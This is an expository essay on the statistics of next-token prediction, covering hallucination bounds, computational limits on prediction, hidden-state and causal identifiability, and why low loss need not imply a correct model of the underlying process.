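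Neither model can predict the random variation, which adds 1 to the expected squared error of each. Ignoring the effect adds another 0.1² = 0.01, while estimating it from n plants adds 1/n, because the average of n plants has a variance of 1/n around the true average.

| Plants observed | Expected squared error, ignoring the effect | Expected squared error, estimating the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
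| 100 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 400 | 1.01 | 1.0025 |

The false model predicts better until there are about 100 observations. If the effect were 0.01, the threshold would be about 10,000. This is consistent with the theorem that the true probabilities have the lowest loss, because the second forecaster doesn't know the true probabilities. The forecaster has the right kind of model but has to estimate the effect, and a poor estimate can give worse predictions than leaving the effect out.

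A compromise does better than either. With 100 plants, a forecaster who halves the estimated effect adds only 0.005 to the squared error. A quarter of the sampling variance remains, or 0.0025, and the systematic error of 0.05 adds another 0.0025 when squared. Weight decay works similarly by keeping a network's parameters small. So an estimate that is too small on average may give the best predictions from a small sample.

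### Predicting without choosing a hypothesis

Forecasters can combine several models instead of choosing one. They give each model a weight, predict with the weighted average of the models' probabilities, and increase the weights of the models that predicted well. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction, proved in 1978 that the total error of such a mixture is bounded if one of its models is true.

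Let w be the starting weight of the true hypothesis P. The mixture M adds up the weighted probabilities of all the hypotheses, so it gives any sequence x at least the share that comes from P:

M(x) ≥ w × P(x).

Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss on a sequence of any length is at most log₂(1/w) bits more than the loss of P. If the hypotheses are the 0.50 coin and the 0.51 coin, and each starts with a weight of one half, the mixture's total loss is at most 1 bit more than that of the correct hypothesis.

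Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on errors in probability. When each symbol is a 0 or a 1, let p be the true probability that the next symbol is 1, and m the mixture's. Then, for data that follow P,

total expected value of (p − m)² ≤ ½ ln(1/w).

Solomonoff's mixture includes every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and gives a program of K bits a weight of about 2^(−K). If the shortest program for the true process has K bits, the mixture's squared errors add up to at most about 0.35 × K in expectation, however many predictions it makes. For a 1,000-bit program, this limit is about 347. Over a million predictions, the expected squared error therefore averages at most 0.00035, equivalent to a typical error of about 0.02.

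The mixture can predict well without identifying the true hypothesis. After 1,000 tosses of the fair coin, the expected evidence against the 0.51 coin is only 0.2 nats, so the mixture will usually still give both hypotheses substantial weight. But its prediction always lies between 0.50 and 0.51, within 0.01 of the true probability. Hypotheses that make similar predictions take the longest to separate, but confusing them adds little to the predictive loss. If two hypotheses make identical predictions about everything observed, as with the two ways of wiring the lamp and the coin, their relative weights never change, however much data is collected.

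Solomonoff's result implies that, in principle, even if the process behind a collection of text took ten billion bits to describe, his mixture's average loss over ten trillion tokens would be at most 0.001 bits per token higher than the true distribution's. But no computer can run the mixture, because there is no general method for working out what every possible program will do. The bound also assumes that some program can express the true process, and it can't be used to predict when the remaining errors will occur.

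### Facts that appear only once

A good predictor can be uncertain about many facts. When people use it to write, it makes definite statements about those facts, and some of them are false. Researchers call plausible false statements from a language model hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a good predictor has to produce hallucinations about some kinds of fact, even if it learned only from true statements.

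Their result is about arbitrary facts that a model can't work out from a rule, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. The result also assumes that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that the statements it produces with a given probability appear in real text with that same probability on average.

Suppose that the training data consist of 1,000 true sentences about people's lunches, and that 500 of them report a fact that appears nowhere else in the data. If we remove one sentence at random, the chance that the other 999 don't contain its fact is one half. The chance that a new true sentence about lunch reports a fact not in the data is therefore also about one half. (Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this way of estimating the probability of things not yet seen.) So a calibrated model must give about half of its probability to lunches that are not in its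 data. Far more of those are false than true, and the model can't distinguish them, so about half of what it writes about lunch will be false.

Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99 percent for n training documents:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

The bound assumes that the unseen statements are equally likely to be true, on average. It is useful for statements about lunches, because so many false ones are possible that the third term is tiny. It is nearly useless for birthdays, because each person has one birthday and 364 possible false ones, which makes the third term 300/364, or 0.82.

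Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, replaced that term with one that is only 2/364 for birthdays, and extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know." If a fifth of the examples in a training set of 100 million are birthdays that appear only once, a perfectly calibrated model must answer falsely at least 18 percent of the time. The proof compares writing with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this by accepting statements to which it assigns a probability above a certain threshold. If the data aren't enough to distinguish true birthdays from false ones, the model will often misclassify them, and the proof shows that its rate of false statements must be at least about twice its rate of misclassification.

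Kalai and colleagues also explain why training on log loss favors calibration. Suppose the statements to which a model gives more than some threshold probability receive 70 percent of its probability in total but make up only 60 percent of real text. Scaling their probabilities down slightly would lower the loss, at a rate equal to the difference, 0.1. At a minimum of the loss, no such improvement is possible, so the two shares must match, as long as the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning.

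This argument does not apply to a model that matches the true distribution exactly (Q = P). If the training data contained no falsehoods, such a model would produce none, but learning it would take an impractical amount of data. The argument also does not apply to sums, because correct sums follow from rules, or to the titles of books and articles, which usually appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for models to invent references, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause.

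*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the predicted relationship and found that models hallucinated more as the share of facts seen once increased. Deliberately making the models less calibrated reduced hallucination. The paper also cites an earlier theorem by Vitaly Feldman showing that when data contain many rare cases, any learner with a low error rate has to memorize a large share of them.

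Giving up calibration doesn't always help, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that the real cause of hallucination is innovation, their term for any tendency to produce statements that are not in the training data. They prove that, under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. A model could avoid hallucinating by only repeating its training data, but it would give zero probability to every new fact, and its log loss would be infinite as soon as one appeared.

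Their proof relies heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for statements about lunches but not for arithmetic, because a model that has learned arithmetic can write a correct sum it has never seen. The framework also counts a statement as a fact only if it can occur in the source of the training data, so if a model trained on Wikipedia produced a true statement that never appears there, it would count as a hallucination.

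Another reply is that a model can decline to answer, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that hallucinations are not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers using a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated as a model of text. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system can avoid all errors by never answering, and so examines the trade-off between avoiding errors and guaranteeing answers to a wide range of questions.

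Developers try to reduce hallucinations with further training after pre-training. Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining ones partly on tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." On such a test, a guess with a 25 percent chance of being right earns 0.25 points on average. If wrong answers were penalized 9 points, the same guess would lose 6.5 points on average, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 90 percent. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the later version of their paper in *Nature*, again concludes that one-off details lead to unavoidable errors in pre-training, while recurring patterns such as grammar do not.

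The link between loss and fidelity depends on where the error comes from. A model that gives each day of the year a probability of 1/365 for an unknown birthday has the right uncertainty. Its loss is log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, and no other prediction has a lower expected loss given the available evidence. The model gives a false answer only when someone asks it to choose a date.

### Data that are easy to make and hard to predict

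More data would reveal the unknown birthday, but some data remain unpredictable because the necessary calculation takes too long. For example, each line of a list might give the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves, smaller first, as in "8,051, 83, 97". Writing the list takes only multiplication, but predicting it from left to right requires factoring each product. No published method lets an ordinary computer factor the product of two well-chosen 300-digit primes in a reasonable time.

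The product determines the primes, so the rest of the line has zero entropy once the product is known, and a perfect predictor would have no loss on it. As far as anyone knows, a practical predictor would lose hundreds of bits on the first prime, and could then find the second by division. If the list gave the primes before their product, even a simple program could predict the product perfectly.

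Hash functions create a similar problem. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, and is designed to be easy to calculate but hard to reverse. If a web page lists hashes, each followed by the text it came from, predicting the text from its hash requires reversing the function. If the text is one of about a trillion likely passwords, a computer that tries a billion a second will find it in less than 20 minutes. If the text is a random string of 128 bits, the same search could take about 10²² years. A language model with a fixed amount of computation for each token can do neither search in a single step. But lists of hashes or prime products are rare enough that failing on all of them would barely raise the model's average loss.

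Finzi and colleagues prove that the order of the data affects the total loss of a predictor with limited computation. For functions that are easy to calculate and hard to reverse, the loss is higher when the output comes before the input. (This assumes that such functions exist, as most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.) With unlimited computation the order would not matter, because the entropy of a whole line is the same either way. They also show that an efficient model that predicts such a function well in the easy direction can't satisfy Bayes' theorem. The model can calculate outputs from inputs exactly and still be unable to give the right probabilities for the input when given the output.

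### What a bounded predictor treats as noise

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long one. By definition, no efficient program can distinguish the result from coin tosses, except with negligible probability. A million-bit output from a 128-bit seed has at most 128 bits of entropy. A predictor with unlimited computation could try every seed and soon identify the right one. An efficient predictor without the seed can't get its loss noticeably below 1 bit per symbol, the same as for a fair coin.

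On these data, the best practical model has an excess loss of almost 1 bit per symbol, and no amount of training would show that there was anything left to learn. Its probabilities are also completely different from the true ones. The theorem that zero excess loss implies Q = P therefore applies only when excess loss is measured from the true entropy, not from the lowest loss possible with limited computation. Limited computation is another reason why the constant in a scaling law may be higher than the entropy of text.

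Kalai and colleagues also apply their bound on errors to this case. If a user asks a model to decrypt a message and the model can't break the code, it can't distinguish the correct answer from a false one. A calibrated model will then produce false answers for the same reason that it produces false birthdays.

Finzi and colleagues propose a way to separate what a bounded predictor can learn from what looks random to it. Consider all the programs that can predict the data within a time limit, and choose the one with the smallest total of

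length of the program + expected loss on the data,

with both in bits. They call the length of that program the epiplexity of the data, and its expected loss the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that is worth learning within the time limit.

Suppose that a dataset has a million symbols and that only three programs run fast enough:

| Program length (bits) | Loss on 1 million symbols (bits) | Total (bits) | Total for 10 million symbols (bits) |
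|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 10,000,100 |
| 20,000 | 700,000 | **720,000** | 7,020,000 |
| 60,000 | 680,000 | 740,000 | **6,860,000** |

For a million symbols, the second program is best, so the epiplexity is 20,000 bits. The third program's better predictions save fewer bits than its extra length adds. With ten times as much data from the same source, they save more than it adds, and the epiplexity rises to 60,000 bits. So the amount of structure worth learning depends on the amount of data as well as the time limit.

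Finding the best program is impossible in practice, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. One method adds up how far the loss is above its final value throughout training. A large total suggests that the network learned a lot of information. This method is easy to calculate, but it isn't rigorous and usually gives an estimate several times higher than that of their more careful method, in which a student network learns from a teacher. The two methods mostly rank datasets similarly.

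One test of the idea used cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbors. The networks received a random starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later, which the starting row completely determines. With rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, the networks quickly learned to predict perfectly. With rule 30, whose output looks random, they made no progress. With rule 54, which produces a mixture of order and disorder, the loss fell slowly and the estimated epiplexity was high. The rules are about equally simple, and a predictor with unlimited computation could have predicted all three perfectly.

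A higher loss can accompany more useful learning. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position first, so that the network had to predict moves that would lead to it. The second format was harder to predict, so its loss was higher, but its epiplexity was also higher. After further training, networks that had learned from the second format were much better than the others at judging which side was ahead in a position, and about as good at chess puzzles. These results support the idea that harder prediction led to better representations of the board, but the researchers did not examine the representations themselves.

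A predictor with limited computation may also need abilities that the data-generating process doesn't have. In Sutskever's example of a detective novel, the writer can choose the culprit first and then write the clues, whereas the reader has to work back from the clues. Finzi and colleagues tested a simpler case by running rule 30 for four steps and hiding some of the starting cells from the network. With h cells hidden, the loss approached h bits, the lowest possible. But the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with h, as we would expect if the network had to test every possible combination of hidden cells, which the program that generated the data never did.

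Finzi and colleagues also gave networks a table of probabilities for moving between eight symbols, with some probabilities missing, followed by a sequence generated from the full table. To predict well, a network had to use the given probabilities and estimate the missing ones from the sequence. The networks' final losses matched those of a predictor that did both, although the process that generated the data only looked up probabilities in the full table. The researchers conclude that learning to predict data can involve more than copying the process that generated them.

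Epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, not whether that structure matches the real process. Another experiment with rule 54 illustrates the difference. Some networks had to predict the final row directly, while others could work through the steps in between. At small computing budgets, the direct networks predicted better, and their estimated epiplexity rose with more computation. Finzi and colleagues think these networks were learning about patterns that move across the row and collide, which makes it possible to predict the result without calculating every step. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity fell sharply, probably because those networks had learned the short rule that generated the data. If so, the networks with less computation had learned a more complicated model than the real one.

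## Incomplete data: hidden causes, missing cases and untried actions

With unlimited data and computation, a predictor could learn every birthday, factor every product of primes, and so reach zero excess loss. It could still be wrong about the process that generated the data, because the data may not record the causes of what happened, may leave out some kinds of cases, or may come from people who never tried certain actions.

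### Different machines with the same output

Suppose one machine repeatedly tosses a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time. A second machine has two coins, one that always lands heads and one that lands heads 60 percent of the time, and picks one of them at random before each toss. A third machine does the same with a 90 percent coin and a 70 percent coin. All three give the same probability to every sequence of heads and tails, so no amount of data about the tosses can show which machine produced them.

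These are simple examples of hidden Markov models, machines whose next hidden state depends only on the current one and whose output reveals the state only indirectly. *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (2026) calls two models output equivalent if they give the same probability to every finite sequence. Equivalent models can differ greatly in size. For example, the simple nonunifilar source has two states, but the counter that perfectly predicts it can also generate it and has infinitely many.

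The ambiguity often shrinks when the hidden state persists from one symbol to the next. Suppose the second machine keeps its current coin with probability 0.68 and otherwise switches, while the third has coins that land heads 95 and 65 percent of the time and keeps its current coin with probability 0.82. Both machines still produce heads 80 percent of the time and two heads in a row 65.4 percent of the time, so a predictor that sees only the last toss should treat them identically. But the first and third of three tosses are both heads 64.5 percent of the time with the second machine and 64.9 percent with the third, so a predictor with a longer memory has to distinguish them.

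*Masked prediction tasks* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, predicting two symbols jointly from a third determines the parameters of a hidden Markov model, while several separate predictions of one symbol from another may not. More generally, if we know the number of hidden states, the probabilities of long enough sequences determine almost every model, apart from the names of its states. *Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries* (2026) cites this result, called generic identifiability. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have probability zero if the parameters are picked at random from a continuous range. The machines that pick a new coin at random before each toss are among the exceptions. We need to know the number of states because a model with more states can always generate the same observations, as *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors*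 (2013) points out.

One endless sequence can also reveal less than many shorter ones. If a machine picks either an always-heads coin or an always-tails coin at the start and keeps it forever, someone who watches a single run can predict every toss after the first but never learns how often the machine picks each coin. *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (2015) explains that an observer who can restart the machine many times can distinguish any two models that are not equivalent, which is sometimes impossible from a single run.

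*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) assumes that hidden concepts generate text and gives conditions under which a next-token predictor can recover them, up to a limited set of transformations. Because these conditions concern how text is generated, a low loss alone doesn't confirm that real text meets them. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) reports that changing how models of text-based environments were trained improved their representations' quality by up to 57 percent and their predictions over many steps by up to 98 percent, while their single-step accuracy stayed the same. But accuracy is coarser than log loss, so the single-step probabilities may have improved even if the top answers didn't.

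### Underdetermination

Philosophers call the general problem the underdetermination of theory by evidence, because more than one theory can fit everything anyone has observed. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea that mechanisms are hidden and only their effects are visible to John Locke and David Hume. Hume wrote that nature "has kept us at a great distance from all her secrets."

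A scientific realist would answer that there is a fact about which machine is in the box, so a model with zero excess loss may still be false. The realist would add that we can have reasons besides its predictions to prefer one theory, such as its simplicity or its fit with the rest of what we know. An instrumentalist regards theories as tools for predicting observations, so a model with zero excess loss may be as good as a model can be. Choosing between two theories that predict the same observations is then a matter of convenience.

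The instrumentalist's answer works only if the theories agree about everything observable. Someone could open the box and count the coins, or take one away. Two models that predict the same observations when people just watch often predict different observations when someone interferes.

### Cause and effect with two variables

Consider two variables, X and Y, that are each 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and that agree 80 percent of the time. The four possible pairs have these probabilities:

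| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **X = 1** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **X = 0** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

These data could come from a process in which X is a fair coin toss and Y copies it with probability 0.8. They could equally come from one in which Y is the coin toss and X copies it. In a third possible process, a hidden coin toss causes both, and each variable copies it independently with probability 0.887. (Two such copies agree with probability 0.887² + 0.113² = 0.8.) Perfect models of all three processes have the same log loss, 1.722 bits per pair.

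The processes respond differently to an intervention. If X causes Y, setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.8. If Y causes X, setting X has no effect on Y, which remains a fair coin toss.

| Process | Probability that Y = 1 after setting X to 1 | Probability that X = 1 after setting Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A hidden variable causes both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

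The data do limit the answer to between 0.4 and 0.9. In the half of cases where X would have been 1 anyway, setting it to 1 changes nothing, and these cases contribute 0.4 to the probability that Y = 1. In the other half, nobody has observed Y with X = 1, so these cases could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5. These limits hold for any process that fits the data, including those in which X affects Y and a hidden variable affects both.

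Someone who treats a prediction as a causal effect can even get the direction of the effect wrong. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a drug that helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom are resistant. In the data, 74 percent of patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32 percent of those who don't. A perfect predictor given only whether a patient took the drug would output those probabilities. But only 25 percent of patients would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40 percent if nobody did.

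### The causal hierarchy theorem

To generalize this, Bareinboim and colleagues use Judea Pearl's structural causal models. In such a model, a function determines each observed variable's value from other observed variables and from unobserved background variables, which follow a probability distribution. To represent an intervention, we replace one variable's function with a fixed value and leave the others unchanged.

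Every structural causal model determines the answers to three kinds of question, arranged in layers. The first layer covers association, such as how likely recovery is among patients who took a drug. The second covers interventions, such as how likely recovery would be if everyone took it. The third covers counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who took the drug and died would have survived without it. The causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every structural causal model, the answers in one layer do not determine all the answers in the layer above. As with hidden Markov models, a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception.

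The first layer never fully determines the second. Bareinboim and colleagues show that for every causal model, another model gives exactly the same observational probabilities but disagrees about some intervention. If the variables in the original model depend on one another, the other model can replace all those dependencies with a single hidden cause, as in the third process above.

If the variables are independent, the second model adds an effect that never shows up in the data. Suppose half of all patients take a treatment, half recover, and recovery is unrelated to treatment. The treatment may do nothing, but Bareinboim and colleagues construct a second model in which a quarter of patients would recover only with the treatment, and none of them gets it. Both models produce the same data, but in the second, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters.

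A randomized trial would distinguish these two models, because it assigns patients to the treatment by chance. It still wouldn't answer every counterfactual question. If half the patients recover with the treatment and half without it, the treatment may make no difference to anyone, or it may cure half of them and harm the other half.

Causal inference from observation is still possible under the theorem. The theorem applies when we allow every causal model with the same observed variables, and we often know enough to exclude some of them. If X always happens before Y, then Y doesn't cause X. If we also know that nothing hidden affects both, then the probability of 0.8 is the effect of setting X to 1. Pearl's do-calculus is a set of rules for working out which effects follow from observational data and a diagram of what can affect what. In fields such as Newtonian physics, researchers may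 know the mechanisms themselves and can then calculate the effect of an intervention directly.

Patterns in the data can also reveal part of the diagram, given further assumptions. Suppose that two switches are independent of each other but that both are related to whether a bell rings. If the bell had caused the switches' positions, the switches would normally be related too. To rule this out, the researcher has to assume faithfulness, which means that independence in the data doesn't come from effects that cancel out exactly. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that researchers sometimes justify such assumptions with expert knowledge and sometimes by arguing that they exclude only a negligible share of possible models. *Causal Inference* (2025), which compares the main frameworks in the field, treats the need for extra assumptions as what separates causal analysis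 from the study of associations.

Predictors can also learn from records of interventions. If the data include reports of an experimenter setting X to 1 and what then happened to Y, a model with zero excess loss has to predict those outcomes correctly. Text contains many such reports, but they may have little effect on the average loss. Suppose Y causes X, one case in 1,000 is an experiment on X, and in those cases a model gives Y = 1 a probability of 0.8 when the correct value is 0.5. The model loses an extra 0.32 bits in each experiment, or about 0.0003 bits per case on average.

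### Cases that never occur

The loss also does not constrain a model's predictions in contexts outside the support. The even process, in which 1s come in runs of even length, shows how much this can matter. A model can track the process's hidden state by counting either the 1s since the last 0 or all the 1s since the first 0 in the sequence. Every completed run has an even number of 1s, so the two counts are always both even or both odd, and both methods predict the process perfectly.

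Suppose that a faulty connection drops one symbol, so that 0110 arrives as 010, a sequence the process never produces. The first method restarts its count at the last 0 and correctly gives each symbol a probability of one half. The second has counted a single 1, so it gives probability one to another 1. If the next symbol is a 0, its loss is infinite, and its count remains wrong until another error happens to correct it. The loss on error-free data gives no reason to prefer the first method.

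The method a trained model uses depends on its inductive biases, which are a learner's built-in preferences for some solutions over others. These biases come from the network's design, its starting values and the training procedure. For example, recurrent networks do better than transformers on long strings in the odd-or-even task.

Training loss alone can't show which of two networks will predict new data better. *Position* (2024) argues that test loss, the loss on new data from the same source, has a similar limit for language models. It can't distinguish between models that have all reached its minimum, so researchers have to study inductive biases to explain what those models do on other kinds of input. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) frames the problem as whether the test loss has a unique minimum, and studies how models continue prompts unlike their training data.

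To see why such prompts are ambiguous, suppose every training text is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, as in "aaabbb". These texts follow two rules, one about order and one about number. A prompt that starts with "ba" breaks the order rule. Two models that predict every training text as well as possible might still continue this prompt differently, with one balancing the numbers and the other not.

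Many possible contexts are so rare that they never appear in a language model's training data. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences, more than twelve times the number of tokens in a training set of ten trillion. Most of those sequences make no sense, but many sensible longer ones will also be missing. Users' prompts needn't follow the frequencies in the training data either, so a context with almost no weight in the loss may be common in use.

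### Text without its circumstances

What people write depends on facts, goals and situations that the text itself may not mention. Corielli (2026), in *Formalizing the Sufficiency Gap*, a companion to the paper "When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?", separates three distributions that are easy to confuse. The full process gives the probability of the next token given both the earlier text and the circumstances. The marginal law of text averages over the circumstances:

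P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | text, circumstances) × P(circumstances | text).

The third is the model's own distribution. Zero excess loss on text means this distribution matches the marginal law. It matches the full process only if the earlier text contains all the information about the circumstances that affects the next token, a condition Corielli calls sufficiency.

His example is a source of 0s and 1s that switches between two hidden regimes. In the alternating regime, each symbol is the opposite of the last. In the random regime, each symbol is a fair coin toss. Suppose the source stays in its current regime with probability 0.9 at each step and is equally likely to start in either. After five alternations in a row, an ideal observer gives the alternating regime a probability of about 0.8. This probability never rises above 0.82, however long the pattern continues, because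 the regime may have just changed.

If the alternating regime has a probability of 0.8, the best prediction is that the next symbol alternates with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which gives a distribution with an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the source is actually in the random regime, the next symbol has an entropy of 1 bit, so the ideal predictor is much too confident. Corielli calls the difference of 0.53 bits a sufficiency gap and argues that it gives such a predictor "false authority."

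Across all occurrences of this history, the next symbol alternates 90 percent of the time, as the predictor forecasts. The forecast is overconfident in the random regime and underconfident in the alternating one, but it is right on average. No predictor with the same information could achieve an average loss below 0.47 bits, so a better model of the same text wouldn't help. Knowing the regime would reduce the average loss to 0.20 bits, because only the random regime, which has a probability of 0.2, would leave any uncertainty. The missing information therefore accounts for 0.27 bits of the loss.

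Adjusting the output cannot solve the problem either. Developers can raise a model's temperature, which makes its probabilities more even. At a temperature of 2, the 0.9 becomes 0.75, which is closer to the truth in the random regime. But in the alternating regime, the same change raises the chance of producing a wrong symbol from 10 to 25 percent.

Outside evidence can help, such as a retrieved document or the output of a program. Corielli represents it as a signal that names the true regime with probability γ. If the signal indicates the random regime, Bayes' rule gives these results:

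| Reliability of the signal (γ) | Probability of the alternating regime | Probability that the next symbol alternates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (uninformative) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The signal changes which regime is more likely only when its reliability exceeds 0.8, the probability of the wrong regime given the text alone. Only a perfectly reliable signal eliminates the gap. The calculation also assumes that the model has learned what the signal means. If no similar signal appeared in training, even an accurate one may not improve the prediction, because contexts that contain it are outside the support of the training data.

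The example shows that a perfect model of text can be misleading about a particular situation, but not how often this happens with real text. The circumstances that matter for the next sentence may be mostly clear after a long document but very uncertain after a short question from a stranger.

### Actions that nobody tried

Even if a model includes actions, its data may contain too little variety in them to show the effects of interventions. Let z be a machine's speed relative to its usual speed, and let a be its throttle setting. Suppose that the next speed is 0.5z + 0.3a and that the operator always sets a equal to z. Then the next speed in every record is 0.8z.

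A model that predicts 0.8z and gives the throttle no effect makes no errors on these data. Neither does one that predicts 0.8a and ignores the current speed. In fact, any two weights that add up to 0.8 fit perfectly. They disagree once someone moves the throttle differently:

| Current speed and throttle | True next speed | Model using 0.8z | Model using 0.8a |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1, a = 1 (as recorded) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
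| z = 1, a = 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| z = 1, a = −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

Data from an operator with a less steady hand would help, but more data from the same operator wouldn't. Suppose the throttle differs from the speed by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model that ignores the throttle then has an average squared error of 0.3² × 0.1² = 0.0009. If other disturbances add random noise with a variance of 0.36, it takes about 2,400 observations to reach 3 nats of expected evidence against this model. If the standard deviation is ten times smaller, it takes about 240,000.

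### When prediction does recover the effects of actions

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a model that predicts as well as possible must recover both the hidden state and the effect of every action. The models in the paper receive complicated observations, such as camera images, instead of the state itself. An encoder turns each observation into a short list of numbers, and a predictor uses that list and the action to predict the next observation's list. This is the approach of the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), a design associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

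The theorem makes strong assumptions. The state z is a list of d numbers that follow a standard normal distribution, which means that they are independent and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each observation contains the full state, although in an unknown and possibly very distorted form. The next state is

Az + Ba + noise,

where the matrices A and B describe the effects of the current state and the action, and the noise is Gaussian. States and actions are jointly Gaussian in the data, and the distribution of states doesn't change over time. The encoder's output must also follow a standard normal distribution. Without that rule, an encoder could turn every observation into the same list, which would be perfectly predictable and useless.

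Two quantities, which Zhang and colleagues call margins, then have to be positive. The first determines whether the encoder finds the state. Along each direction of the state space, some share of the next state's variance is predictable from the current state and action. The margin is

smallest predictable share − (largest predictable share)².

The larger share is squared because an encoder could replace a direction that is hard to predict with a distorted version of one that is easy to predict. If a direction has a predictable share of 0.8, nonlinear features of it, such as its square, have a predictable share of at most 0.8² = 0.64. With shares of 0.7 and 0.6, the margin is 0.6 − 0.7² = 0.11, so the true directions are easier to predict than any such feature. With shares of 0.8 and 0.4, the margin is 0.4 − 0.8² = −0.24, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

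The second margin is the variance that remains in the actions once the state is known, measured in the direction where the actions vary least. It is zero for the operator who always sets the throttle equal to the speed. The first margin is positive in that example (0.64 − 0.64² = 0.23, with the noise included), so a model could recover the speed perfectly and still be wrong about the throttle's effect. In general, if the action is always a fixed multiple K of the state, the data determine only the sum A + BK, which was 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 for the machine.

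If both margins are positive, every encoder-predictor pair with the lowest possible error recovers the state and the average effect of every action, up to a single rotation or reflection that applies to both. This is stricter than linear identifiability, which also allows stretching and skewing, because the rule about the encoder's output fixes the scale in every direction. The predictor is also correct for actions far larger than any in the data, because the result assumes linear dynamics, Gaussian actions, which have no upper limit, and a continuous predictor.

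For imperfect models, Zhang and colleagues separate the excess error due to the encoder from the error due to the predictor. If the encoder's excess error is small enough compared with the first margin, its average squared distance from a rotated copy of the true state is at most a constant times

encoder's excess error / first margin.

The error in predicting the next state has a similar limit, plus a term for the predictor's own error. The theorem doesn't give a value for the constant, so it shows how the errors scale but not how large they are for a particular model.

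This limit applies only to actions like those in the data. For other actions, a small error can become much larger. Zhang and colleagues show that, for any δ, some predictor with an excess error of exactly δ on the recorded actions has an error of δ/ρ on actions that have the same average in each state but vary around it with a variance of 1, where ρ is the second margin. For the unsteady operator, for example, ρ = 0.1² = 0.01. The model that ignores the throttle has an error of 0.0009 on the operator's own actions and 0.09, a hundred times larger, on the more varied ones. The result doesn't show that training tends to find such predictors, and others with the same δ may do much better.

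Experiments with simulated data followed the predicted pattern. Zhang and colleagues trained models on four kinds of distorted observation while varying how much the actions differed in any given state. With no variation, the models predicted the results of recorded actions accurately but those of other actions badly. Their predictions improved as the variation increased, although the encoders had recovered the state well throughout. In a separate test, errors changed smoothly as the first margin went from negative to positive, which suggests that a positive margin is sufficient but not necessary. The researchers also used the models to choose sequences of actions to bring the system to a goal. With too little variation in the training data, the chosen sequences could end far from where the model had predicted. With enough variation, this error almost disappeared.

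## What action needs from a model, and what success proves about it

So far, each prediction has started from an observed context. When a model writes a long answer or a robot follows a plan, later predictions start from the results of earlier ones, so a model with low average error on recorded data may still perform badly. It is also hard to infer from an agent's success that its model is accurate, because an agent can do a job perfectly with a model that is wrong about everything irrelevant to the job.

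### Do small errors multiply?

Suppose a question has only one correct answer, 200 tokens long, and a model has a 1 percent chance of getting each token wrong. The model writes the whole answer correctly with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. Yann LeCun has used this argument against language models that write one token at a time. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) traces earlier versions to research on imitation learning.

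The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if errors are never corrected. If the model, or a program that checks its work, corrects 99 out of 100 errors, the chance that at least one survives falls from 87 percent to about 2 percent. Errors are easier to catch in code, which a programmer can test, than in a biography. Many questions also have more than one correct answer, so an unexpected token isn't always an error. And the argument applies only to imperfect models, whose small errors add up over a long text, as the chain rule for excess loss describes.

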